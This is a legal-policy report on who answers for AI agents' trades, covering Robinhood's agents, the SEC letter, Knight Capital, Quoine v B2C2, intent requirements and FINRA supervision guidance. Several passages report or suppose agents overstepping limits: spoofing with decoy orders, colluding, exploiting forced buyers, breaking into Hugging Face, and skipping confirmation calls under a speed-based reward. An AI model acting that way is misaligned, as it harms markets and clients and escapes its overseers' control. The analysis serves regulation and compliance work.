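Registration would change a great deal for the customer. Troutman's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* explains that an adviser must take reasonable steps to learn a client's goals and to research an investment before recommending it, and that the advice must serve the client's best interest. In the example, someone would have had to ask whether the customer could afford to lose $1,500 and properly research the drug maker. The agent can already read all of the customer's Robinhood accounts, which gives it some of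 the information an adviser would need, but it is uncertain whether anyone has a duty to make the agent use it.

LexBlog says the adviser could be the agent's developer, the platform that deploys it or the firm that licenses it to users. The lawyers expect the SEC may decide which one it is case by case, through enforcement actions that could take years in court. The customer in the example would be unlikely to litigate for that long over $1,500.

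Rules against fraud and market manipulation raise a separate difficulty because many depend on intent. US commodities law, for instance, prohibits "spoofing", which means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before it fills. LexBlog points out that an autonomous agent could place and withdraw orders without anyone having that intent. The spoofing rule covers futures, which agents on Robinhood can't yet trade, but Finder reports that the rival broker Webull already lets outside agents trade them.

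### Automation that the platform supplies

Other brokers have built the automation themselves, which leaves fewer companies to argue over a loss. Public, a US retail broker, began to roll out its Agents on 31 March, two months before Robinhood's launch. Miczulski reports that customers must approve an agent before it goes live and that everything stays inside one authenticated environment. (Roberts lists Public among the firms that accept outside agents too, so it may offer both.)

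SoFi, an online bank and broker, launched Composer in late June, just after buying the company that developed it. Composer follows rules that customers set and can test on past prices before switching them on. The rules may still lose money, but customers can know beforehand when Composer will buy.

| Product | What makes the trading decisions | What the customer settles beforehand |
|---|---|---|
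| Robinhood, outside agent | A model on an AI platform the customer picks | The deposit and the instruction; approvals where available |
| Robinhood Agents | A model from Robinhood's list, using Robinhood's tools | The deposit, the instruction and trade limits; approvals on by default |
| Public's Agents | An agent inside Public's own platform | Approval of the agent before it starts |
| SoFi's Composer | Fixed rules | The rules, after a test on past data |

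The in-app Robinhood Agents are the hardest to classify. Roberts reports Robinhood's view that hosting agents is not financial advice and that an agent's suggestions and actions are like answers from the internet or a friend. That is persuasive for one of the simpler instructions in Roberts's article, "Buy $200 of Ford stock", because the customer has already picked the share. It is much less persuasive for an agent that looks for opportunities overnight. Unlike a friend with a stock tip, the agent can place the order, and Robinhood offers customers a choice of agents inside its app.

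Robinhood also plans to charge for the agents by the amount of text the model processes, with GPT-6 Luna free until the end of the year. The Advisers Act does not cover a broker if its advice is only incidental to its brokerage and it receives no special compensation for that advice. A fee for using the agent might count as special compensation, though Robinhood could argue that the fee is for computing.

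Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* shows how the company views its role. The agreement covers employees who tested the in-app agent before release, and customers' terms may differ. Robinhood calls the agent a "first-party experience" and provides its tools, skills and trading connection, but attributes everything the agent writes to the outside model. The agreement states in capital letters that the agent is not an investment adviser and gives no recommendations.

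The testers also accepted that with approvals off they might not see quotes and disclosures before a trade, including any that the law requires. They could schedule automations to run as often as every minute. They took full responsibility for manipulative trading patterns, intended or not.

Robinhood's public product page is less precise. Robinhood advertises the in-app agents there and repeats its statement that it does not control or supervise "these AI agents", but the statement appears in a passage about third-party agents that customers connect. Finder takes it to cover the in-app agents as well. If that is right, Robinhood is disclaiming supervision of a product that it assembled, named and offered to about 29 million customers. A court or regulator would probably give the disclaimer less weight for that product than for an agent the customer connected.

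Other brokers outside the United States have followed the open model. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* names IG Group, eToro and ThinkMarkets, which in June released a plug-in that lets assistants such as Claude and Gemini take over a trader's account. ThinkMarkets' chief executive, Nauman Anees, told the magazine that "there is no AI governance or rules". That is an exaggeration, at least for American brokers, whose existing duties still apply. Much of the uncertainty concerns the companies that supply the AI models.

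### The letter of 23 June

Less than a month after Robinhood's launch, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee, led by Bill Foster of Illinois and Brad Sherman of California, sent SEC chairman Paul Atkins a letter with 13 questions. The copy published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026) has seven names, but the next day's press release lists eight, adding Brittany Pettersen of Colorado. News reports have repeated both counts.

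The members quote Robinhood's disclaimers almost word for word, without naming the company. They worry that a model's training data may favour certain companies or products, and that a model may lack information about an investor's circumstances. They also warn of herding, in which many agents trained on similar data buy or sell together and worsen a market fall. They asked for written answers by 31 July.

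| Subject | Questions | What the members want to know |
|---|---|---|
| Before the launch | 1, 2 | Whether the SEC consulted brokers and AI firms, and whether it gave approval or relief |
| Safeguards | 3, 5 | Whether it requires or recommends controls such as order limits, trade approvals and logs |
| Legal responsibility | 4, 6, 7, 8 | What brokers and developers owe investors, and who must register |
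| Models and data | 9, 10, 12 | Whether models can comply with the law, who may use customer data, and what happens if an agent acts on false or planted information |
| Markets | 11 | Whether similar agents could cause herding or manipulation |
| Powers | 13 | Whether the SEC has enough authority or needs a new law |

In Question 2, the one most relevant to approval, the members ask whether the SEC gave any broker or AI developer formal approval, no-action relief, an exemption or interpretive guidance for the launch of agentic trading. No such document appears to be public, and Robinhood mentions none in its launch announcement.

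The SEC may well have given no approval because Robinhood didn't need any. A registered broker can generally offer customers a new way to send orders without the SEC's permission. Robinhood's September announcement describes weekend share trading as "pending regulatory review" but attaches no such condition to agents that trade on a customer's behalf. Robinhood thus expected a regulator to review weekend trading before it reviewed the agents.

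The SEC's staff can choose to issue guidance on software. On 13 April, six weeks before Robinhood's launch, they published a statement on when certain interfaces for preparing crypto securities transactions require broker-dealer registration. Its title, as listed in the SEC's *Speeches and Statements*, limits it to crypto. A similar statement on AI agents would have answered part of the letter before it was sent.

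The members ask in question 4 what obligations and liability AI developers have when their agents trade for retail investors. They note that these companies have so far worked largely outside securities regulation. If the SEC replied that a developer has no obligations until it meets the definition of a broker or adviser, its answer to question 4 would depend on its answer to question 7, about when an agent or its developer must register.

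Question 7 covers four categories: broker, dealer, investment adviser and "associated person", which roughly means someone who works for or controls a registered firm. Treating an agent like a member of the broker's staff would suit Robinhood's in-app product, because the broker would then have to supervise the agent. It would make little sense for an outside agent, which the broker can't train or correct.

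In Question 6, the best of the 13, the members ask whether a customer's decision to use a third-party agent changes or removes any of the broker's own obligations, and they list nine, from cybersecurity to Reg BI. The answer probably differs among them. A broker must seek the best reasonably available terms for a customer's order and keep records of it, whether a person or a program sent it. Reg BI, though, applies only when the broker makes a recommendation. So the SEC could truthfully say that the customer's choice removes none of the broker's duties, even though the duty that would have protected the customer from the drug maker never applied.

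The members also encourage the SEC to revisit its 2023 proposal on predictive data analytics, which the agency withdrew in June 2025. The proposal would have required brokers and advisers to deal with conflicts of interest in the technology they use with investors, such as an app that steers customers towards trades that earn the firm more. It concerned firms' own use of technology, so a revived version would apply more easily to Robinhood Agents than to a chatbot the customer connects. Dealing with conflicts of interest also wouldn't stop a model that has none from making very bad trades.

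### Atkins's position

Atkins had set out his view before both the launch and the letter, in a speech that MFDF's *SEC Chairman Paul Atkins Highlights Innovation-Focused Approach to AI Regulation* (2026) dates to 8 May. He said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He called it "understandable but erroneous" to treat AI as a break in history that requires an entirely new regulatory regime, and said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use.

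This was consistent with his earlier remarks in *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (Atkins, 2026), where he compared the questions AI raises with ones the SEC had faced before and recalled a commissioner's warning in the 1970s that the agency was falling behind the technology of the firms it regulated. His position has advantages, because a rule written for the models of 2026 could be out of date within a year, and a broker that knows it will be held responsible for a tool has a reason to test it.

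The principle works well when one firm builds and runs the tool. If Composer misread a customer's rule and bought the wrong fund, SoFi could not blame the customer's choice of software. The principle should also cover much of what Robinhood does with its in-app agents, since Robinhood selected the models and built the tools around them.

In the drug maker example, Robinhood supplied the account and the connection, the AI company supplied the model, and the customer joined the two and gave the instruction, so all three "deployed" something. Robinhood should clearly be responsible if its connection sends an order twice or lets the agent trade in the wrong account. The customer should be responsible for an instruction to take large risks. But if the model chose badly, the obvious firm to hold responsible is the AI company, which the SEC may not regulate. The customer would have to rely on ordinary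 contract or product liability law, and the AI company's terms probably limit its liability too.

*Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a blog post on elmerdata.ai (2026), makes much the same objection: the principle may fail where different parties provide the advice, the execution and the control. Joe Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, goes further. In an article summarised in the firm's *Agentic AI and securities law*, he argues that the categories of securities law assume people doing the work in supervised firms, and calls on Congress to act promptly. He expects the central issue to become "who is responsible for putting that system into the market". That is a better test than who triggered the trade, but it would also be hard to apply to an outside agent, because the AI company put a general assistant on the market, Robinhood put a trading connection on the market,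 and only the customer combined them into a trading system.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the loss with the customer. Self-directed investors have always been free to follow a newspaper column or a bad tip, and their brokers don't compensate them when they lose money. If brokers had to cover losses caused by outside models, most would probably accept only their own. Some customers would then go back to the workarounds that Robinhood says its connection replaces, which might mean giving an agent the password to their whole account. That is much riskier than letting the agent trade in a separate account with a small deposit.

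The argument is weaker when customers don't understand what they have delegated. A person who reads a tip still decides whether to buy, but the customer in the example learned about the drug maker from a notification after the purchase. A sensible compromise would hold the broker responsible for the controls it can operate, such as order limits and approvals that work for every agent, and hold the AI company responsible for how its model performs once it markets the model for trading. The SEC could require those controls from brokers, which it already regulates, but it would need a broad reading of the Advisers Act or a new law from Congress to hold the AI company responsible.

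### No public reply

The SEC does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. On 13 August, two weeks after the deadline, elmerdata.ai had found no response. The agency may have replied to the members privately.

The silence is weak evidence of what the SEC thinks. The letter was a request with no legal force, and its signers belong to the minority party, whose letters agencies often answer late or not at all. Atkins has continued to speak about AI, saying in November that it could make markets more efficient but depended on the integrity of its data (Bulusu, 2026, *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*). But in his July statement on the agency's rulemaking plans, which elmerdata.ai checked, he announced no rule on agentic trading.

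## Knight Capital and Quoine v B2C2: who answered for earlier automated trades

The SEC has not said publicly who answers for an AI agent's trades, but regulators and courts have dealt with older software that traded badly. In 2013 the SEC penalised the broker Knight Capital for weak controls, although nobody there had meant harm. In Quoine v B2C2, in 2020, Singapore's highest court decided what a trading firm "knew" about trades two programs made overnight. The programs in both cases followed fixed rules, and part of the Singapore court's reasoning depends on that.

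### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight was a broker-dealer in Jersey City that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. In its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the SEC traced the failure to a router called SMARS, which split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to exchanges and other trading venues.

Knight wrote new router code for a retail order programme that the New York Stock Exchange planned to start on 1 August 2012. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight also reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power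 Peg still worked.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the morning of 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the reused switch turned on Power Peg. Power Peg no longer had its counter, so it kept sending child orders after it had filled the parent order.

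In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, which nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

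Staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen didn't display the firm's limits, lagged when trading was heavy and couldn't block orders.

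Technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working, which turned on Power Peg there too. Knight had given them no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so even a good kill switch might have gone unused for some time.

### Liability for weak controls

The Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) dates from November 2010. It applies to brokers that have direct access to an exchange or let customers trade through that access. These brokers must have automatic limits that take effect before an order reaches the market. They can't rely solely on staff noticing a problem afterwards, as Knight's staff did.

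| What the rule requires | What Knight had |
|---|---|
| A block on orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm | A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, with no link to the order system |
| A block on duplicate orders and on orders of the wrong price or size | Checks before orders reached the router, but no comparison of what went in with what came out |
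| A written description of the controls | A document that left out an important trading desk until July 2012, a year after the rule took effect |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls work | Reviews that never considered a malfunction in the router |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | A certificate that Knight had "processes" to comply |

The SEC had to show that Knight's controls were not "reasonably designed" to manage the risk, but it did not have to show that anyone there wanted to disrupt the market. A firm with sensible controls should therefore have a defence if something freakish happens, but Knight was poorly placed to use it. A second technician could have found the missed server in a simple check. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed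 that desk's system without asking whether others could fail in a similar way.

Knight agreed to pay $12 million. NYU School of Law's enforcement database entry, *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, records that the firm also accepted a censure and had to hire an independent consultant. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* describes the case as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss was a much stronger reason for other firms to improve their controls. But that incentive existed because Knight's own capital was at stake. When a third-party agent trades a retail customer's deposit, the customer takes the loss and the broker may lose nothing.

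The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules, because the router marked short sales as ordinary sales and Knight had not arranged to borrow the shares. Nobody at the firm had decided to sell short that morning, yet the SEC called all of these violations "willful". Under the case law it cited, the word means only that the person with the duty "knows what he is doing", even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. That is a broad reading when the staff didn't know what the router was doing. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested the SEC's reading.

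The Market Access Rule fits AI agents fairly well because it doesn't depend on who or what chose the trade. A broker's controls should stop an agent that sends the same order 500 times or tries to spend more than the customer has. They probably would not have stopped the purchase of drug maker shares in the Robinhood example, because the order was of ordinary size and the customer could afford it. The rule protects markets and brokers from errors, and was not meant to protect customers from bad investments.

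### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

Knight's trading partners mostly kept their gains, because the stock exchanges' published rules for cancelling erroneous trades covered only a handful of the stocks. The cryptocurrency exchange Quoine had no such rule in its contract when its own system failed in 2017, according to the Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020).

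Quoine ran the exchange and also traded on it as a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. It made about 98% of the market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords and forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin, and the existing orders ran out over six days.

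On 19 April Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. To repay their loans, it automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer. By then the best offers came from B2C2, another market maker. B2C2's software normally set prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

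The two systems made 13 trades at or just below the fallback price. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. The borrowers didn't have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative.

Quoine discovered the trades the next day and reversed them. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won in 2019 before the Singapore International Commercial Court, in *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd*. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". A month before the trades, it had posted a risk notice on its website reserving a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the trial and appeal courts both held that the notice had not become part of the contract. An exchange that wants the power to undo an agent's trades therefore needs to state it clearly in its terms beforehand.

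### Whose knowledge counted

On appeal, Quoine relied mainly on the law of unilateral mistake. Under that law in Singapore, a contract is void if one party was wrong about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court may also set a contract aside if the other party merely ought to have known, but only if that party behaved unconscionably.

Neither side knew about the trades as they happened. The Singapore Court of Appeal ruled four to one that the court had to look at what the programmers knew, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer set it to do. At B2C2, the main programmer was Maxime Boonen, a director who had designed nearly all of its trading software. The judges asked whether, when he chose the fallback price, he knew or should have known that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit such a mistake.

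The majority found that he was not. Boonen had first set a very high fallback price, then lowered it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. He mainly wanted to keep the software running when the exchange had few orders, and to protect B2C2 if a trade at that price ever went through. To foresee what happened, he would have had to predict "a perfect storm" that began with Quoine's faulty update. The majority also thought that the borrowers' mistake was to assume that the exchange would not fail, and that they were not mistaken about the price as a term of the contract.

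Quoine was therefore liable for reversing the trades, with damages to be decided separately. It had caused the fault, but it lost because it broke its own terms.

The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority's test required a programmer to predict the future. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen had practically answered that himself when he sent Quoine an email at 6:15 the next morning headed "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't accept every result of an obvious malfunction.

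Mance would have let Quoine undo the trades even though Quoine was at fault. He pointed out that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same trades without anyone being at fault. But a court could refuse to undo a trade if an innocent third party had since bought the coins.

The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm and had not negotiated a right to check the price before a trade became final. Enforcing such trades gives traders certainty, which matters when they quickly resell what they buy. B2C2's software had sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before the reversal. Still, Mance has the better argument on these facts, because B2C2 knew almost at once that something had gone badly wrong and no third party had objected.

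### When the program is not deterministic

The majority framed its rule for deterministic programs, which always give the same output for the same input. The trial judge had expected the law to develop further, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to "have a mind of its own".

The programmer's knowledge was a sensible test for B2C2's software because the software always gave the same output for the same input and could not develop its own responses to new conditions. The second property is more important. A developer can often adjust an AI model to give nearly the same answer each time, but still can't predict what it will do in a market it has never encountered. A judge also couldn't learn from the model's code why it chose a particular price.

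It is also hard to identify the programmer of an AI agent, because the model, the trading tools and the instruction may come from three different parties.

Suppose a customer tells an agent to sell some ether "at a good price" and goes to bed. The agent finds an almost empty exchange, infers that borrowers will soon have to buy at any price, and asks for 10 bitcoin per ether. B2C2's software asked for the same price because Boonen had set it as a fallback, whereas this agent chose it to exploit the borrowers' trouble. Neither the customer nor anyone at the AI company had considered that borrowers might be forced to buy. If a court looked only for a person with the relevant knowledge, the customer would probably keep the windfall, even though a human trader who reasoned as the agent did might well lose it.

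The majority's approach would still partly work, because it counted anything that the programmer, or the person running the software, learned before the contract was formed. A customer who saw the first strange trade and let the agent continue could not rely on having been innocent at the start. If the agent had also written in its log that the buyers were trapped, but nobody had read it, a court would have to decide whether that text could count as anybody's knowledge.

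Mance's test adapts more easily to AI because it doesn't depend on what anyone knew at the time of the trade. However, it comes from a dissent and would help only with glaring errors. Any trader can see that a price 250 times the market rate is wrong, but a price 30% above the market rate for a thinly traded token may be high without being a mistake.

### Contracts that no person knows about

The majority and the dissent in the Singapore case both accepted that two programs could form a contract without their owners knowing. Nearly all American states have enacted the same principle by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law. Under section 14, two parties' programs can form a contract by interacting "even if no individual was aware of" what they did or of the resulting terms. A program can also form a contract with a person.

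UETA calls such a program an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool. Unlike a tool, a human agent, such as an estate agent, can owe duties to a client and can exceed the client's authority. The official comment explains that whoever uses a tool is responsible for its results, because a tool has no will of its own. The drafters had in mind programs that could act only within their preset instructions. They foresaw that AI might one day act autonomously, and left the courts to interpret the definition of "electronic agent" if that happened.

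If a customer's AI agent orders a $900 camera from an online shop, the customer therefore can't escape the contract just because nobody saw the order. The outcome is less certain if the customer had told the agent to spend no more than $300. The shop would argue that the customer chose the tool and must accept its results, while the customer would argue that the order was never theirs. Section 14 doesn't settle this, because it covers how a contract can be formed, not the limits of an agent's authority. Whether a bank must refund the payment depends on separate rules.

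UETA also offers little help with mistakes by the customer's own software. Section 10 lets a person undo a slip, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the other party's program gave no chance to correct it. For most other errors, the ordinary law of mistake applies. Many American courts apply it more flexibly than the Singapore majority did, and may release a party who was wrong about a basic assumption if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable. The borrowers in *Quoine* might therefore have had a better chance in the United States.

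### Offences that require intent

Most fraud and manipulation offences require scienter, a guilty state of mind. In securities fraud it usually means an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud.

A trader can be convicted over orders that software placed. In November 2015 a Chicago jury convicted the high-frequency trader Michael Coscia of spoofing. Steven McNamara, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, called it a case of first impression under a new anti-spoofing provision. The programmer who wrote Coscia's trading software testified that Coscia had asked for something that would work like a decoy. The jury could find Coscia's intent in the design he had requested, much as the Singapore court looked for Boonen's intent in his reasons for the fallback price.

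With an AI agent, there may be no such request. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) summarises an article by the firm's lawyers, who cite academic studies in which AI agents discovered collusive and manipulative strategies without human direction. A customer might ask only for the highest possible profit, and the agent might find that it can buy more cheaply by placing a large sell order as a decoy and quickly cancelling it.

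In June, Joe Hall of Davis Polk wrote that manipulation law assumes "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". He returned to the problem in September in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, using the example of a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's agents had broken in without any person telling them to. Hall asked how regulators could respond to something similar in the securities markets, and whether there is a substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

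Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). But Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that prosecutors face the same gap in computer crime law. They must prove that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the main federal hacking statute for a charge.

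Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that reports on the incident would read like an indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The substitution makes the harm vivid, but it also adds the missing element, intent. An employee can intend to break in, and the law can sometimes hold the employer responsible for that, but it has no settled way of doing so for software.

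### Possible substitutes for intent

Recklessness would require the smallest change. American appeals courts generally accept it as enough for securities fraud, at least when someone ignored a danger so obvious that they must have known about it. A firm that saw its agent place decoy orders in a test and launched it anyway would be a good candidate for a finding of recklessness. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident can say it didn't know. That is persuasive about agents in general, but a court may want evidence that the firm knew about the specific danger in its own product.

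The evidence may also be spread across several employees. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) describes a ruling that a company has scienter only if a single official has the required state of mind, so a plaintiff can't combine what several employees knew. If an engineer sees the decoy orders and an executive who doesn't know about them approves the launch, it is possible that neither is reckless. Courts differ on how strictly to apply this rule. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates the futures markets, interprets spoofing as requiring more than recklessness.

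A regulator can avoid much of this difficulty by charging a firm with failing to supervise. The SEC can sanction a broker that did not reasonably supervise someone who broke the law, but that charge normally requires a person who committed the violation. The Market Access Rule has no such requirement, so Knight was liable for its poor controls, whatever anyone there knew or wanted. A regulator could likewise ask whether a broker tested an agent for manipulative trading, watched for it and could stop it. *Artificial Insider* (2026), a Georgetown student note on insider trading (trading on confidential information), similarly urges financial institutions to adopt policies written specifically for AI, because existing law does not cover all the risks.

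This is probably the best available answer for brokers and banks. It gives them a reason to prevent harm and does not require a court to guess why a model acted as it did. But it applies only to firms that have a duty to supervise. Retail customers and AI developers without a financial licence generally have no such duty under securities law.

Strict liability would go furthest, since the person responsible would have to answer for the result even after taking every reasonable precaution. It works best for mechanical rules, such as the requirement to mark short sales correctly, where Knight's good intentions made no difference. It suits manipulation less well because cancelling an order is usually legal. Market makers cancel orders constantly as prices change, and often only the purpose separates a spoofer from a trader who has changed their mind. To remove intent from the offence, lawmakers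 would have to define the forbidden pattern precisely, for example by the order's size, how quickly it disappeared and whether the same account was trading in the other direction.

Strict liability could be limited to the profit. Under American law, directors, senior officers and large shareholders who buy and sell their own company's shares within six months must already hand over any profit to the company, whatever their reasons for trading. A similar rule for AI agents could take the gain from a customer whose agent had spoofed the market without treating the customer as a criminal. It would do nothing about an agent that distorted prices and lost money.

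## Compliance teams: what FINRA asks of firms and how far firms let agents act

A broker that uses an AI agent has to answer for its controls, as Knight did. The compliance team is largely responsible for designing those controls. It must decide what the agent may access or act on, record the decision and later show an examiner that people followed it. In July, *AI compliance testing surges as SEC steps up scrutiny of advisers* (Almazora, 2026) reported an industry survey in which 85% of firms called AI their top compliance concern, up from 57% a year earlier.

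### What a compliance officer must be able to show

FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, the main supervision rule for American brokers, requires a firm to have a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law, and written procedures for each type of business it does. According to FINRA's *Supervision*, a summary of this rule and two related ones, the procedures should name the people who carry out each review and describe what they do, how often, and how they document it. A firm can rent software from someone else but keeps final responsibility for supervision.

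FINRA wrote Rule 3110 for people. Before registering an employee, a firm must look into their character, qualifications and experience. It must also assign the employee a supervisor and hold a compliance meeting with the employee at least once a year. An agent has no employment history to check, but the firm can still put a named person in charge of it. That person should not be the employee who built the agent, because the rule generally bars supervisors from overseeing their own work or having their pay set by people they supervise.

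A principal (a senior employee registered to supervise others) must also review the firm's securities transactions and document the review in writing. FINRA lets firms concentrate on the riskiest trades instead of studying each one in detail. This works when a supervisor knows what an employee's bad trades tend to look like, but an agent might split one bad decision into 300 small orders, each too small to attract attention.

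An ordinary order record also isn't enough to reconstruct an agent's decision. It shows that an account bought 40 shares at 10:02, but not what the agent had read beforehand or which version of the model was running. Even a full log has limits, because a model's written explanation may not match what led to the order.

Rule 3120 requires the firm to test its supervisory procedures at least once a year and report the results to senior management. A supplier may replace its model several times between annual tests, so a firm that uses an agent also needs to test after every significant change. The firm has to know about a change to test it, so the compliance team would want the supplier's contract to provide advance notice of new versions and the option of staying on the old one for a while. A small broker may not have the bargaining power to get either from a large AI company.

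The firm must also name a chief compliance officer to FINRA under Rule 3130. Each year the chief executive certifies that the firm has processes to write, test and update its procedures, and that the two have met to discuss those processes. A chief executive could sign this honestly without having heard of the agent, so the certificate is useful mainly because it requires a meeting where the compliance officer can bring the agent up.

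### FINRA's advice on agents

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), released on 9 December 2025, has separate chapters on generative AI, outside suppliers and record-keeping. An agent built on another company's model can fall under all three. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes that FINRA's report was the first in the annual series to discuss the risks of AI agents.

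FINRA's AI chapter, *GenAI*, lists seven risks of AI agents. An agent may act without human approval, exceed the authority its user gave or meant to give, or take so many steps that nobody can trace how it reached the outcome. It may mishandle sensitive data or lack the specialist knowledge a task needs. A poorly designed reward may steer it towards the wrong goal, and it still has the usual faults of generative AI, such as invented facts and bias. These risks can combine. If a firm scores a payments agent on how quickly it clears requests, the agent may start to skip the phone call to confirm that the client asked for the transfer.

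FINRA suggests a formal approval process that involves business and technology experts, followed by thorough testing and continued monitoring. The monitoring may include storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version the firm used and when. For agents, FINRA says firms "may wish to consider" where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict the agent's actions.

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the report to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, or adapted quality testing, as evidence that a firm's procedures are reasonably designed, although the report's advice is not phrased as an order. That reading is a sensible one for a firm to adopt, because an examiner will judge its procedures after something has gone wrong, when it will be awkward to explain why the firm ignored published advice.

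FINRA followed up in January 2026 with observations from its conversations with member firms. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026) dates the observations to the 27th. In the post *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, wrote that agents were moving from discussion into early practical use. He described six types of agent, for conversation, software development, fraud detection, trade surveillance, office workflows and trade execution, and stated that the post created no new requirements.

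Ruppert also pointed out that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees. An experienced clerk who sees an elderly client suddenly ask to wire $50,000 abroad may hesitate and phone a relative, even if the form is complete. Firms rely on this kind of hesitation but have never written it down, so they may not notice it is missing until an agent has taken over the clerk's work.

The 2027 report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. FINRA warned that agents can drift beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. Its suggested safeguards include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also suggested barring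 agents from trading, payment and account-modification systems.

A year earlier, FINRA had asked firms to consider where a person should approve an agent's work. It now suggests keeping agents entirely out of systems that move money. A firm that runs one of the trade execution agents Ruppert described in January can't do that. It may keep using the agent because FINRA's suggestion isn't binding, but it would be wise to document why its other controls are good enough.

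Account modification belongs on the list even though it moves no money. If an agent changes a client's address or telephone number, the firm's next warning could go to a thief. Rule 3110 already requires firms to have a documented way to confirm or follow up changes of address and transfers to outside accounts. FINRA reported a notable rise over the past year in criminals taking over customer accounts with stolen credentials.

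### The firm's agents and the customer's agents

FINRA addressed the 2026 advice to firms that use AI "in the course of their businesses" and to those developing agents. The advice wasn't about agents that customers connect to their own accounts. The safeguards in the 2027 report probably aren't about customers' agents either. If FINRA wanted those agents kept out of trading systems, it would be condemning a product that Robinhood has offered since May, which it is unlikely to do in a list of suggested practices.

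A broker could therefore bar its own agents from the order system while accepting thousands of orders from its customers' agents. This has some logic, because an employee's agent may be able to reach every client's account, while a customer's agent reaches only one. But it also means that nobody at the firm has tested the agents that can trade.

Rule 3110 and the Market Access Rule still matter for customers' agents. Rule 3110 requires a firm to have written procedures for the types of business it does, and taking orders from outside agents is arguably one of them. The procedures could set out which connections the firm accepts, what behaviour would lead it to suspend one, and who handles complaints that an agent misunderstood its customer.

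It is less clear whether FINRA's advice covers agents that a broker supplies to its customers, such as those in Robinhood's app. If FINRA treats them as the broker's own agents, its advice on trading systems is incompatible with the product's purpose.

A broker's employee might also connect a personal agent to a personal account. Rule 3110 requires firms to review trades in the accounts of staff and close family for signs of insider trading, and to investigate suspicious ones promptly. If the agent bought shares in a company that the employee's firm was secretly helping to sell, the firm would have to investigate even if the employee truthfully said that the agent picked the company. A compliance team might reasonably ask staff to disclose such agents, or forbid their use.

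### What British firms report

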